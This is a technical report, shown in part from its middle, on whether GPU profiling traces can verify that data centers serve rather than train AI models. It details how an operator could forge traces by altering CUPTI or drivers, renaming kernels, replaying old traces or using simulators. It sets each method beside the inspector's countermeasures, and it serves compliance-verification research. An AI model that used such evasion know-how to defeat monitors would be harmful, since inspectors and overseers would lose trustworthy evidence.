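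The inspector should ask which clock the tool used. If the tool didn't register its own, CUPTI on Linux uses the server's system clock, which an administrator can set to any time. Timestamps of zero are a weak clue that the tool did register its own clock, because NVIDIA says that before CUDA 13.1 a bug could produce them when a tool had done so.

### Replacing or intercepting CUPTI

Even if an inspector insists on a profiling tool that both sides have examined, the operator can alter the layer beneath it. Programs usually load CUPTI from a separate library file on the operator's disk. The operator could replace that file, or use interception, which here means placing software between the genuine library and the tool to read or change the data passing between them.

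Loading extra code into a CUDA program is routine. eunomia-bpf's *CUPTI Profiling API Injection Tutorial* explains how CUDA's own injection mechanism loads a profiling library into any CUDA program without changes to its source code, and engineers use it to measure programs they did not write. Reading a program's source code therefore does not reveal everything that runs inside it.

Building a convincing substitute for CUPTI takes much more work than modifying the tool. NVIDIA has changed the layout of the kernel record at least three times since the version that preceded CUDA 13.0, and the substitute has to match the layout and quirks of the version that the operator declares. It also has to work while the job runs, because one training step can fill several buffers and the substitute can't correct the records in a buffer once the tool has received it. If the job uses many GPUs, the altered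 times also have to agree across all the GPUs and servers.

An altered CUPTI library can put the same false data in both the raw records and the exported file, so comparing the two no longer exposes the change. The inspector could check the library file against NVIDIA's published release using a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does). But the operator's system reads the file, and could supply a clean copy for the check while running an altered one. NVIDIA also supplies CUPTI in a static form that becomes part of a program, in which case there may be no separate library file to check.

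### The driver and the operating system

The driver and the operating system's kernel sit below every program on the server. An administrator can install modified versions of both, and can read or change the memory of any ordinary program. An operator could use a modified driver or kernel to alter the GPU's time readings before CUPTI collects them. An unmodified CUPTI would then build well-formed records from false times.

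Changing records before CUPTI processes them makes some relations easier to satisfy, because CUPTI itself adds the correlation IDs and converts all the times in the same way, which keeps the links intact without any forging. A false time can still put a kernel before its launch call or make it overlap another in its stream. The trace can also still conflict with memory use, the other GPUs, customers' records and an outside power meter, because these depend on the work the chip really did. Tampering at a deeper level defeats checks of the software above it but gives the operator no control over records kept elsewhere.

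Changing records in the driver requires specialists who know how it handles timing data, and they may have to redo parts of their work when NVIDIA updates it. NVIDIA has published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs inside the operating-system kernel, which makes this easier, although other parts remain closed. A well-resourced state could carry out such a project.

### What Blackwell's hardware timestamps change

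On older chips, CUPTI times kernels by adding software instructions around the work and using semaphores, which are memory locations that the GPU updates to signal progress. Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100's, introduced a Hardware Event System that produces these times in hardware. NVIDIA added support for it in CUDA 12.8 and says it gives more accurate times with minimal overhead.

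This stops the operator from distorting the times by altering the added instructions. As before, the readings wait in a buffer, whose size a tool can set since CUDA 13.5, and then pass through CUPTI and the tool to the file. NVIDIA says the system improves accuracy and speed but does not claim that it protects the readings from the machine's owner.

According to NVIDIA, a tool that uses the hardware times cannot collect the times when the host queued and submitted each kernel, so the inspector loses two useful checks. The manual also lists errors for using hardware times on virtual GPUs, GPUs that the operator has partitioned and GPUs in confidential-computing mode. The last restriction matters because confidential computing is the mode in which a GPU can attest to its own configuration.

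A tool that requests hardware times may not get them. Since CUDA 13.3, a tool can make the request before the driver has started, and NVIDIA notes that CUPTI may then fall back on the older method if the machine does not support hardware times. CUPTI reports the fallback to the tool, so an inspector who receives only the file depends on the tool to pass that on.

### What signed firmware protects

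The chip checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it. Changing the firmware invalidates the signature, so an operator cannot load an altered version that reports false times. To get around the check, the operator would need NVIDIA's signing key, a flaw in the check, or an older signed version with a known weakness that the chip still accepts. If the inspected party is a government with legal power over NVIDIA, it might also try to compel the company to sign a special version.

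The firmware's signature covers its code, not the data the GPU produces. Once a time reading reaches memory that the host's software can change, the signature can't be used to tell whether the reading has been altered. The signature also doesn't cover the driver or the programs that developers run on the GPU, and it keeps no history of them, so a GPU with genuine firmware can still train a forbidden model.

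Outsiders have limited means of checking how the GPU's firmware works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examines how the GPU starts up, protects data and attests to its state in confidential-computing mode. Its account draws on scattered documents and experiments, with reasoned speculation where direct information was unavailable. An inspector who relies on the firmware must therefore partly trust NVIDIA's description of it. The chip might instead sign a statement about the workload, but such attestation needs hardware support beyond signed firmware.

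### Running the inspector's own profiler

An inspector could bring a profiling tool and send its records straight to a computer outside the data center. Edits to the exported file and changes to the operator's tool would then not affect the inspector's records. Until recently, the one-subscriber rule could prevent this. The April 2026 version of NVIDIA's *CUPTI Callback API* states that a second subscriber receives an error, as does any subscriber if the operator started the program under one of NVIDIA's own tools, such as the profiler Nsight Systems. CUPTI can report the name of the blocking tool, but NVIDIA's *CUpti_SubscriberParams* shows that each tool supplies its own name.

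CUDA 13.3 moved support for several subscribers in activity tracing from beta to production, and NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2026) for that version are dated 27 May. Each subscriber can choose which kinds of records it receives and has its own count of dropped records. An inspector can now in principle record a program alongside the operator's profiler, if the operator runs a recent enough version and allows several subscribers. An inspection agreement would have to require both conditions.

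Two recordings of the same run should agree, so comparing them can reveal tampering. If the operator's tool deletes a kernel, the inspector's recording will still have it. But small differences can have innocent causes. According to NVIDIA, CUDA 13.5, the newest release as of early December 2026, fixed a bug that gave the second subscriber kernel times of zero when hardware timestamps were on. Each tool also supplies its own buffers, so the two can lose different records.

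A second recording does not catch changes below the tools, because if the operator has altered CUPTI or the driver, both subscribers receive the same false records. The inspector's tool also runs inside the program it observes, on the operator's operating system. That system loads the tool, provides its memory, sets its clock and carries its network traffic. Signing the records inside the tool does not help much, because the signing key would be in memory that an administrator can read.

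The program can interfere too. CUPTI has a function that a program can call to check whether a tracing session is under way, so a dishonest program could behave differently while it is being traced. Other code in the program could also end the inspector's recording by calling the function that detaches CUPTI, which NVIDIA offers to any tool. The inspector's tool could attach again, but the trace would have a gap. The agreement should treat an unexplained gap as a failed inspection.

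A tool that attaches after CUDA has started can't get the records that describe the GPU itself, although NVIDIA provides a way for it to list the streams that already exist. The inspector should therefore start the program with the tool attached. Even then, the tool records only the programs it is attached to, so the operator could train in another program and never show it to the inspector.

Operators would also object that an inspector's code inside a serving program might be able to read customers' prompts or the model's weights. They would want to examine the tool first, and perhaps to run it behind software that restricts what it can reach. Operators control that software too, so each added layer gives them another place to change the records.

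### Why NVML has the same weakness

The operator can change NVML's readings as they pass through the GPU's driver to a library on the host. The readings are therefore not a reliable independent check on a trace, even though they come from sensors rather than from the program. This is why Rahman and Tajdari's detector needs special hardware to work against an operator.

Forging power readings is less work than forging kernel events. At one reading per second, a GPU produces 86,400 power readings a day, compared with at least 14 million kernel events. The readings also have much less structure, with no names or correlation IDs to match. The operator still has to make them fit the trace, so that power falls when the kernels stop, but the operator holds both records and can adjust either one.

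CUPTI can write similar readings into the trace itself, including power, temperature and clock speed. If a trace's power readings rise and fall with its kernels, an inspector might take that as confirmation that the trace is genuine. Comparing the two can catch careless edits, but a modified driver could forge both the readings and the kernel records.

### Existing tools and the missing demonstration

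Software that sits between a program and the GPU is common and usually legitimate. HAMi, an open-source tool for sharing GPUs between containers (isolated groups of programs on one server), intercepts calls to NVIDIA's libraries so that each container sees only its share of the memory. Run:ai's fake-gpu-operator simulates GPUs in a cluster and produces made-up usage readings, so that developers without GPUs can test other software. NVIDIA sells software that presents one GPU as several virtual ones, and CUPTI has a function that reports whether a GPU is virtual. An inspector who finds such software should ask what it does before treating it as evidence of cheating.

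These tools show that programs routinely accept altered GPU readings, but none is designed to produce a trace that would pass the tests for order, links, speed, memory and shared operations. There appears to be no published demonstration in which someone altered or invented the CUPTI records of a real training job and an informed examiner then tried to find the changes. Until now, few people had a reason to try this, because engineers collect traces to fix their own programs and gain nothing by falsifying them.

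Without a demonstration, the most practical open question is how long a skilled team would need to fool a careful inspector. A trial could answer it at modest cost. One team would train a model on a few servers and alter the traces, first with access only to the exported files and then with control of CUPTI and the driver as well. A second team would try to tell the altered traces from genuine ones. The trial would replace the guesses about effort in the first table with measurements and show which of the seven relations expose altered traces in practice.

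## Does renaming kernels make training look like serving?

Renaming the kernels is the easiest change an operator could make to a trace, because no other field depends on the names. An inspector who then searches the file for words such as "backward" or "optimizer" will find nothing. But renaming doesn't change how many kernels ran, in what order or for how long, and in the running example the number and duration of kernels differ between training and decoding by a factor of more than a hundred.

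### Where the names come from

Most kernel names begin as function names in source code. The compiler stores each one in the compiled program as a symbol, a text label for the function's code. In C++ the symbol also encodes the function's argument types, which makes it hard to read, so profilers translate it. According to AMD's *Kernel naming and filtering using rocprofv3*, the company's profiler leaves out the arguments by default, and the user can ask for the original symbol instead.

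Some profilers store a kernel's name separately from the records that use it. A question on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Timing Data from Nsight Systems (from the sqlite report)*, shows an exported file with a table of text that holds each kernel's full name with its arguments and a short name without them. The kernel records point to entries in that table, so changing one entry renames every launch of the kernel.

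Other names come from libraries and compilers. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiled four language models in vLLM, an open-source serving program, on an H100 NVL (a version of the H100 with more memory). Most of the matrix multiplications ran in NVIDIA library kernels whose names begin with nvjet_hsh. Attention ran in a kernel called FlashAttnFwdSm90, where "Fwd" stands for forward. Training programs use the same kind of library for their multiplications, so the operator can keep those names and mainly needs to rename the backward attention and optimizer kernels.

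Some kernel names include the number format, such as fp8 for 8-bit numbers, but this is a poor sign of serving. Scher and Thiergart doubt that precision can reliably separate training from inference, since developers have also trained large models in 8-bit formats.

Programmers can also choose names freely. One GPU compiler, whose source code is on the Rust documentation site docs.rs, stores a kernel's name as a text option separate from the kernel's body, and a comment in the code describes the name as being for debugging. NVIDIA's Tools Extension (NVTX) lets a programmer give a stretch of the program any label, such as "decode", and CUPTI can pass these labels to the profiler.

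Nothing checks these names against what the code computes. In NVIDIA's documented kernel record, the name is a pointer to a text string. NVIDIA tells programmers not to modify the string, but only because all records of the same kernel share it.

An operator can rename a kernel in the exported file or in the source code before compiling it. Renaming in the source is harder to detect because the program then contains a kernel with the false name. An unmodified copy of CUPTI will report that name, and so will the inspector's own profiler if it runs alongside.

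### The backward pass as 277 decode steps

Suppose the operator trains the 8-billion-parameter example model and labels the 1.33 s backward pass as decoding. The H100 needs at least 4.8 ms per decode step, so at most about 277 steps fit in 1.33 s. Real servers take longer per step. Siavashi and colleagues measured 5.27 ms per token for Llama 3 8B with a single request, which would allow about 250 steps, even though their H100 NVL has faster memory than the example's H100.

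The kernels in the relabelled trace don't form 277 repeated decode steps. The backward pass goes through the 32 layers once and uses two multiplications for each weight matrix. With four matrices per layer, as in Siavashi and colleagues' vLLM runs, that makes 256 large multiplications. They average 5.2 ms each, about as long as a whole decode step. In genuine decoding, each step goes through all 32 layers with at least seven kernels per layer, so 277 steps would run at least 62,000 kernels.

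| | Relabelled backward pass | Genuine decoding for one request |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the layers | 1 | Up to 277 |
| Main kernels | About 256 | About 62,000 |
| Average duration | 5.2 ms | About 21 µs |
| Order within a layer | Feed-forward part, then attention | Attention, then feed-forward part |
| Output tokens | None | Up to 277 |
| Memory the job needs | 64 GB in the compact setup | About 17 GB |

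(The feed-forward part of a layer processes each token separately after attention has combined information across tokens.)

The operator could reply that its server is slow. *KernelSight-LM* (Yao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of language-model serving, offers a way to judge this claim. Leaving aside a minimum launch time and a correction for unevenly filled hardware, it estimates a kernel's duration by multiplying the shortest time the chip's speed limits allow by a factor η, which is 1 for a kernel that reaches the limit and larger for a slower one.

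In Llama 3 8B, the multiplication that prepares the inputs for attention uses a 4,096 by 6,144 weight matrix. The matrix takes up 50 MB, so a decode step for one request needs at least 15 µs to read it. In a training step on 16,384 tokens, each multiplication by the same matrix takes about 2.1 ms at 40% of the chip's peak. Labelling that multiplication as decoding implies an η of about 140, while the complete decode step that Siavashi and colleagues measured has an η of about 1.3. A single kernel can be less efficient than the whole step, but it is very unlikely to be a hundred times less efficient.

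Declaring a larger batch doesn't make the label plausible. To account for 2.1 ms of arithmetic at the same efficiency, the operator would have to declare 16,384 requests decoding at once. Even with 100 tokens of context each, their key-value caches would take 215 GB, and the H100 has 80 GB of memory.

### What else the operator has to change

To make the relabelled one and a third seconds look like decoding, the operator has to replace the 256 long kernels with tens of thousands of short ones, each with a believable duration. Each new kernel needs a launch call on the host and a matching correlation ID. If the declared server launches CUDA graphs, as vLLM did in Siavashi and colleagues' runs, each kernel needs a graph ID and a place in the graph instead. The operator also has to remove the host thread on which PyTorch runs the backward pass.

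A forger who renames kernels would also have to correct other fields in the raw records. In Siavashi and colleagues' measurements, the attention-input multiplication for Llama 3 8B launched a grid of 96 thread blocks in every decode configuration. The matrix kernels they list used 384 threads per block and 168 registers per thread. A large training multiplication would usually have a different grid. The inspector cannot calculate the right values, because NVIDIA's rule for choosing kernels is proprietary, but can compare the submitted values with a reference recording of the declared server on the same chip and software version.

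The optimizer's update is short enough to escape notice if the inspector looks only at totals. It takes at least 33 ms, less than 2% of the training step. Siavashi and colleagues found that writing new entries to the key-value cache also took less than 2% of decoding time, so an operator might relabel the update as cache writes. But a server writes to the cache in every layer of every step, whereas the optimizer runs once, after the backward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured GPUs with a probe outside the chip and found that the optimizer update made training particularly recognizable. Renaming kernels does not affect this measurement.

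If the operator claims that the 64 GB held by the compact training setup is the weights plus the caches of about 45 long requests, each decode step would have to read all of it. That takes 19 ms, so only 70 steps would fit in 1.33 s. The operator could more plausibly claim that the memory is reserved but unused, since an honest server can also look nearly full. Siavashi and colleagues, for example, let vLLM take 92% of the GPU's memory. The inspector therefore needs to see the individual allocations and, preferably, how often their contents change. Scher and Thiergart suggest watching for repeated updates to the weights in memory and rate this as feasible within about three years.

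The request log also has to account for the tokens. At 277 tokens per step and one step every 2.0 s, a GPU would produce about 12 million output tokens a day for a single stream of requests. The training job produced none, so the operator has to invent the answers, the prompts and the customers. If several GPUs trained together, the operator also has to remove the 16 GB gradient sum from every GPU's trace file.

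By then the operator has replaced almost every record between the start and end of the backward pass. The forgery is an invented serving trace, and it has to satisfy all seven consistency relations.

### Calling the backward pass prefill

Training is easier to disguise as prefill than as decoding. According to Yao and colleagues, arithmetic typically limits prefill speed, which makes long, compute-heavy kernels normal there. The training step's forward pass resembles the prefill of 16,384 tokens. The backward pass does twice as much arithmetic, so the whole 2.0 s step could pass for the prefill of about 49,000 tokens.

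The shapes of the multiplications don't fit, though. A prefill multiplication takes an array with one row per token and multiplies it by a weight matrix:

(16,384 × 4,096) × (4,096 × 6,144) → 16,384 × 6,144.

To compute the gradient of those weights, the backward pass multiplies the layer's input by the error instead:

(4,096 × 16,384) × (16,384 × 6,144) → 4,096 × 6,144.

The forward-pass multiplication and the weight-gradient multiplication need the same amount of arithmetic, but in the second neither input is a weight matrix, and the result has the shape of the weights. If the trace includes array shapes, the inspector can see this directly. If not, the thread grid is a clue, because the library divides the output into tiles and launches one block of threads per tile. An output a quarter of the size needs a quarter of the blocks, unless the library chooses a different tile size.

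The operator would have to alter these shapes and grids and put the layers in forward order. It would also have to account for about 2.1 billion prompt tokens per GPU per day. That is only about 8 GB of text, so the inspector can't detect the lie from network traffic. A shortage of output isn't proof of training either, because a service that classifies documents might read a great deal and write almost nothing. The inspector would do best to ask who sent the prompts, then request some of those customers' own records.

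### Where the check is weak

Programmers often fuse several operations into one kernel to save time, which leaves one record in the trace instead of many. Siavashi and colleagues describe a kernel that computes a layer's eight selected experts in a single launch (an expert is one of the alternative feed-forward parts in a mixture-of-experts model). Their attention kernel launches one block on each of the chip's 132 processors regardless of the problem's size, so its grid gives no information about the workload.

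Honest operators also have reasons to run one long kernel. Siavashi and colleagues estimate that launching kernels takes up to 30% of a decode step and suggest avoiding this with a persistent kernel that keeps running. A genuine server's trace might then show one long record with an uninformative name, just as a fused training kernel's would. CUPTI can also trace a whole CUDA graph as one unit, which removes the same detail. An inspector can require a record for each kernel in a graph, but can't get separate records from a kernel that the programmer has fused. For a fused kernel, the inspector has to rely on token counts, memory, network traffic and the compiled code. Writing a fused training kernel takes a forger substantial engineering work, and the result may run slower than the standard libraries.

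Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, and some methods leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a pair of small matrices beside each weight matrix and trains only those. At a typical size (rank 16, on all four matrices in each layer), this adds about 36 million trainable numbers to Llama 3 8B. With their gradients and optimizer averages, they take about 0.3 GB in 16 bits, less than the cache of one long request. The gradients summed across GPUs shrink from 16 GB to about 71 MB, and the optimizer's update takes only a fraction of a millisecond.

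The backward pass shrinks as well. It still passes the error back through each layer but no longer computes gradients for the large matrices, so it takes about as long as the forward pass. Its remaining large multiplications each use a weight matrix and have one row per token, as in prefill. The order of the layers and the backward attention kernels still differ, and the program has to keep or recompute intermediate results, though these take little memory with a small batch. After renaming, a LoRA job needs far fewer other changes to look like serving than a full training run does. This matters if the agreement restricts fine-tuning.

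An operator could serve customers most of the time and insert training steps between their requests. Suppose a server runs 15 ms decode steps for 32 requests and spends 2.0 s of each minute on one training step. It loses about 133 of its 4,000 decode steps per minute, so the log shows about 3% fewer tokens than expected. An inspector who compares daily totals would probably attribute the gap to idle time.

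The same trace looks wrong if the inspector examines it second by second, because the training step is still a block of long kernels among thousands of short ones. The H100 also lacks the memory for both jobs at once, since the weights and caches for those 32 requests take 50 GB and training the served model in the compact setup needs another 48 GB. The operator would have to copy data on and off the GPU around each training step, serve fewer requests, or train only a small adapter. Dilution also slows training to one step a minute, a thirtieth of the normal rate, so matching the normal rate would take thirty times as many GPUs. Outside the trace, Kimpson used the GPU's supply current to detect training time-shared with declared inference, typically within seconds.

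### What the compiled code adds

An inspector who doubts a kernel's name can ask for the code behind it. CUPTI can give a profiling tool the compiled code when a program loads a module, which is a package of GPU functions. According to NVIDIA's *CUpti_ModuleResourceData*, the tool receives the module's ID, the size of the code and a pointer to it. The tool has to copy the code immediately, because the data is valid only during the callback that delivers it. NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityModule* states that CUPTI's activity records do not include modules, so a standard trace won't contain the code unless the tool collects it separately. The nvdisasm program in NVIDIA's toolkit turns the code into readable instructions.

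Renaming a kernel doesn't change its instructions, which show what it does. *PTXBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models write GPU kernels, describes how forward and backward attention kernels differ. The forward kernel takes three large arrays (the queries, keys and values). The backward kernel also takes the forward pass's output, the error arriving from the next layer and a smaller array of intermediate results, and it returns three gradients. A kernel that reads those inputs and writes those outputs is a backward kernel, even if it is labelled "decode". Analysts don't need the source code to work out what a kernel does. *Warpline* (2026) traces kernels at the level of compiled code and summarizes their logic along with hardware measurements, so that AI agents can make them faster.

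Compiled code is less helpful for ordinary matrix multiplications, because training and inference can run the same kernel with different inputs. Matching code to a trace is also awkward, because the version of the kernel record that NVIDIA documents as CUpti_ActivityKernel9 has no module or function ID. The inspector may have to match by the kernel's name, which is the field in doubt. CUPTI's instruction-level records include a function ID that the inspector can use to find the module, but collecting them takes extra work and the interfaces changed in CUDA 13.0. As with the CUPTI library file, a determined operator could also hand over a harmless module in place of the one that ran.

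Operators will resist handing over this code, even though it doesn't contain the model's weights or customers' prompts. It shows how a company fuses operations, divides work among threads and uses number formats, which may have taken months to tune. Analysis like *Warpline*'s would help a competitor copy these methods. Part of the code also belongs to NVIDIA, whose kernel libraries are closed-source.

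Much of this exposure is avoidable. The operator could first submit only a cryptographic hash of each module, and the inspector could compare the hashes with those of published libraries. A renamed copy of a public kernel would not match, because renaming a kernel in the source changes the compiled symbol and therefore the hash. Public code that an honest operator compiled with different settings would not match either, so both sides would need to agree on build settings in advance. The inspector would then need to read only the unmatched modules, and could do so on the operator's premises without taking a copy.

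## Can an old or simulated trace be passed off as today's?

An operator can mislead an inspector without editing any records. It could hand in a trace from an earlier day, when the GPUs were serving customers. It could replay old requests through a real serving system and record a new trace. Or it could have a program compute the trace of a serving job that never ran.

| Forgery | What is genuine | GPU time per hour of trace | Main weaknesses |
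|---|---|---|---|
| Stored trace | The records, but not their date | None | Copied timings, old software, that day's power and traffic |
| Rerun requests | Everything except the customers | One hour on each GPU | Customers' own records, cost under frequent tracing |
| Simulated trace | At most the host's half | None after a few hours of measurement | Too-regular timings, no matching power draw, meaningless answers |

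### Handing in a stored trace

A stored trace passes every test that uses only the file, because a real GPU produced it. An operator can change its date by adding the same number to every start time, which leaves all durations, gaps and links unchanged. The raw records also identify the GPU, but the operator can replace that identifier throughout the file.

The age of the software used to record a trace is harder to hide. *Revati* (Agrawal, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM received more than 2,800 code changes in the first half of 2025, about 15 a day. Such changes can alter which kernels run and in what order, and newer versions of CUPTI add fields to the raw records. The inspector can therefore compare the trace with a reference recording of the declared version. An operator could declare an old version to match its stored trace, and this would not prove deception, because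 honest operators also postpone updates. A change of model would be harder to hide, because customers would know that the service had switched.

Copied timings are the best evidence of reuse, because two genuine recordings almost never share a long sequence of kernel durations. To check for copies without keeping every old trace, an inspector can split each trace into blocks of about 1,000 kernels and store an 8-byte hash of each block's durations. The example server from earlier runs a decode step of at least 224 kernels every 15 ms, or about 1.3 billion kernels a day, so the hashes take up about 10 MB per GPU per day. If the durations themselves determine where each block ends, the blocks still match when the operator starts its copy at a different point.

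The operator can defeat the hashes by adding a few random nanoseconds to each duration, but a copy with added noise still resembles the original. Suppose the noise is k times as large as the genuine variation between decode steps, both measured as standard deviations. The correlation between copy and original is then

1 / √(1 + k²).

One minute of the earlier example's decoding has 4,000 steps. Once the inspector has allowed for batch size, two unrelated minutes correlate at about 0.016 by chance, so a correlation of 0.2 would be strong evidence of copying. To get below 0.2, the operator would have to add noise 4.9 times as large as the genuine variation to the copied step times. The step times would then vary five times as much as they should, and a reference recording would expose this. The test requires the inspector to keep the duration of every step, which takes about 23 MB per GPU per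 day at four bytes each.

The stored trace also shows the busy and quiet periods of the day it was recorded, not today's. An operator can pick an old day with similar total traffic, but not one that matches today's traffic second by second. Simple outside equipment can be enough for this comparison. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's power readings with those of an ordinary smart plug for 49 workloads and matched the two records to within half a second.

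### Rerunning stored requests

If the operator replays old requests through a real serving system, the new trace passes the tests of order, speed, memory and shared operations because the events in it happened. Its date, software version and machine identifiers are correct, and it matches the readings from an independent power meter. The only false part is the claim that customers were making those requests at the time.

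Replaying old requests could help an operator that has declared more serving capacity than its customers need. Suppose it declares 1,000 GPUs for serving, its customers keep 300 busy, and it trains on the other 700. When the inspector asks for traces, the operator pauses the training and runs old requests on the 700 GPUs until the recording ends.

The operator's cost depends on how much the inspector records. Agrawal and colleagues give a cloud price of $2.50 to $7 per hour for an H100, so one traced hour on 700 GPUs costs $1,750 to $4,900. The operator loses 0.6% of its training time if the inspector records one hour a week, and can never train on those GPUs if the inspector records all the time. Short notice also helps the inspector, because the operator has to save its training state and load the serving model before the recording begins.

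The inspected party could save GPU time by running the requests for half an hour and stretching the recording to an hour with a false clock, which CUPTI lets a tool supply. No kernel would appear to run faster than the hardware allows, but every kernel would take twice as long as in a reference recording, and the recording would cover twice the time that passed on the inspector's own clock.

Requests are easy to obtain. A company that serves a model has its own logs, and anyone else can use public datasets. Microsoft has published the arrival times and lengths of requests to language models on its Azure cloud, BurstGPT is a similar dataset from Azure's OpenAI service, and Moonshot AI released request records with its Mooncake serving system. *Simulate Before You Scale* (Guhathakurta, Toslali and colleagues, 2026) combines arrival times from the Azure data with realistic request lengths from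 a generator built on other production records. It estimates that serving 10,000 requests to a 70-billion-parameter model at 10 requests per second takes about 18 minutes. If the job occupies a server with eight H100s, it costs $6 to $17.

These datasets leave out the text of the requests, but an operator could fill the requests with random words. A serving program schedules its work by the number of tokens and hardly at all by their meaning. It can also be set to ignore the model's signal that an answer is complete and continue to a fixed length, as Da and Kalyvianaki (2026) did in *LLM-Emu* for one of their models.

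Random words do change some details of the trace. Many real prompts begin with the same text, and servers reuse the cached results for it. *Frontier* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 37% of lookups in this cache succeeded on a dataset of real conversations. For random prompts the share would be close to zero, so the GPU would do more prefill work per prompt than it would in a genuine service. The Mooncake records include codes that show which prompts share text, so a user can reproduce this effect. In mixture-of-experts models, the text also determines how evenly tokens spread over the experts, which affects kernel times.

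An operator could even record a trace without running the model. *Mystique* (2023) describes how to build benchmarks by replaying a recorded workload's operations in their original order. Engineers use these benchmarks to test hardware on realistic workloads they couldn't otherwise access, and Chakra, a shared format from the industry group MLCommons, makes the recordings easier to exchange. A trace recorded during such a benchmark would have genuine timings, but without the model the server could not answer a question from the inspector.

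### Simulators and emulators

Companies want to know how a serving system will perform before they rent GPUs for it, so researchers have built many planning tools, including simulators that model the whole server in software. A simulator takes a list of requests, groups them into batches as a serving program would, predicts how long the GPU would need for the next step, moves its clock forward by that time and repeats. Vidur, which Microsoft released in 2024, predicts step times with a statistical model fitted to measurements of each setup. BLIS, by Guhathakurta and colleagues, starts from the chip's speed limits and applies corrections fitted once on real systems, so it can also predict performance on GPUs that nobody has measured for it. Frontier, by Feng and colleagues, uses separate predictions for the different operations in a step. Other recent simulators include LLMServingSim 2.0 (2026),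 for systems that mix types of hardware, ServeTwin (2026), for large distributed systems, and Simthesizer (2026), in which a coding agent adds missing features.

An emulator runs the genuine serving or training software and replaces only the GPU. Revati intercepts the software's calls to CUDA, presents a virtual GPU and moves a virtual clock forward by the predicted duration of each batch. LLM-Emu turns vLLM into a server that accepts real requests over the network and answers at a realistic speed without a GPU. It draws its delays from earlier recordings and returns made-up tokens. For training, Yarlagadda, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) built *Maya*, which runs an unmodified training program without GPUs, records every kernel with the shapes of its inputs, and measures the host's time between launches. With some knowledge of how the job was divided, they emulated training on 16,000 H100s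 in 25 minutes.

The table gives the errors that the developers report against real systems.

| Tool | Type | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| BLIS, by Guhathakurta and colleagues | Serving simulator | 6.7% median for the total time of a request, over 36 experiments |
| Frontier, by Feng and colleagues | Serving simulator | Below 4% on average for throughput |
| *LLMServingSim 2.0* | Serving simulator | 2.43% and 1.81% on average in two sets of tests |
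| *ServeTwin* | Serving simulator | 3.6% on average over 27 setups, all within 10% |
| *Simthesizer* | Serving simulator | 2.51% on average for throughput |
| Revati, by Agrawal and colleagues | Serving emulator | Below 5% median for latency |
| LLM-Emu, by Da and Kalyvianaki | Serving emulator | Up to 5.3% for the total time of a request, up to 10.4% for the time to the first token |
| Maya, by Yarlagadda and colleagues | Training emulator | Below 5% for the time per training step |

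These numbers measure different quantities, and developers tend to test their tools where they work well. When Guhathakurta and colleagues ran several competing simulators, including LLMServingSim 2.0, on their own experiments, the median errors ranged from 17% to 619%. Maya's headline number is also uncertain. The text says about 90% of its predictions for 64 H100s were within 1% of the measured time, but the chart's caption says within 10%.

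An operator has an easier task than these researchers because it only has to imitate its own servers, which it can measure as often as it likes. Da and Kalyvianaki needed 3.5 to 4.5 hours of GPU time to record the timings for one setup, which would cost $9 to $32 at the H100 prices above. Once an operator has recorded its timings, it can simulate any amount of trace without a GPU. This matters most under continuous tracing, where rerunning requests is too expensive.

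### Is the error smaller than the variation between real runs?

If a simulator's error were smaller than the normal difference between two real runs, an inspector could not recognize a simulated trace by its average speed. Guhathakurta and colleagues measured this difference by repeating some of their real experiments three times. At moderate load (4 to 15 requests per second), the median time per request had a standard deviation of less than 5% between repetitions. The time between tokens varied by less than 4% at any load. The time per request varied more at higher loads, because small differences in the order of requests grow as queues build up.

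BLIS's errors, 6.7% for total time and 7.1% for the time between tokens, are somewhat larger than the normal variation at moderate load. The emulators come closer. In LLM-Emu's main test, its time per output token was within 0.9% of the real one at every request rate. So in a single recording, the average speed of a well-calibrated emulation can fall within the range of real runs.

Having many recordings helps an inspector detect a simulator, because averaging reduces random variation but not systematic error. If single runs vary by 5%, the average of 25 runs varies by only 1%, so a simulator that is always 5% too fast stands out. LLM-Emu has this kind of error. At the lowest request rate, its first token arrived 6.5% to 9.8% too early in all six setups that Da and Kalyvianaki tested. To detect such an error, the inspector needs reference recordings from the same hardware and software. The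 operator could also correct the error after finding it.

All of these comparisons concern whole requests or steps, but a trace records individual kernels. Feng and colleagues tested predictions for individual operations, and their prediction for the attention kernel was off by 3.5% at the median and by more than 14.2% in the worst 5% of cases. Vidur's predictor, fitted to the same measurements, was off by 55.4% at the median. To judge whether 3.5% is good enough, an inspector would need to know how much the attention kernel's running time varies between real runs with identical batches, and the repeated experiments covered only whole requests.

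### What a simulated trace still lacks

Most planning tools predict one duration for each step. In the earlier example, one decode step runs at least 224 kernels, so a forger who starts from such a tool has to divide each step into kernels and invent the launch calls, the thread grids and the gaps between kernels. Maya's output is closer to a trace, because the host's calls are real and only the kernel durations are predicted. But the emulator measures the host's timing on whatever processor it runs on, so the forger needs a processor that matches the declared server's.

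Simulated timings also tend to repeat. BLIS produces identical output for the same inputs and random seed, and a fitted statistical model gives the same duration for the same batch. LLM-Emu samples real recordings, which preserves the spread of the timings, but its main profile has only about 276,000 samples. A server running 15 ms steps without pause completes 5.76 million steps a day, so simulating a day would use each sample about 21 times on average. A forger can hide the repeats by adding noise, but independent noise lacks the correlations of real delays.

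Simulators that imitate a serving program can miss details of how it behaves. In the vLLM version that Feng and colleagues tested, the server prepares CUDA graphs for decode batches of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 requests and rounds each batch up to the nearest of these sizes, so a batch of 33 runs as 64. A simulated trace with kernels sized for 33 requests would show something that this server never does. Simulators can also overstate the cache. Feng and colleagues found that the usual shortcut, which counts all memory not taken by the weights as cache, did so by 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 27% for a mixture-of-experts model. Revati and LLM-Emu run the real serving software, so they get batching rules like vLLM's right without extra work.

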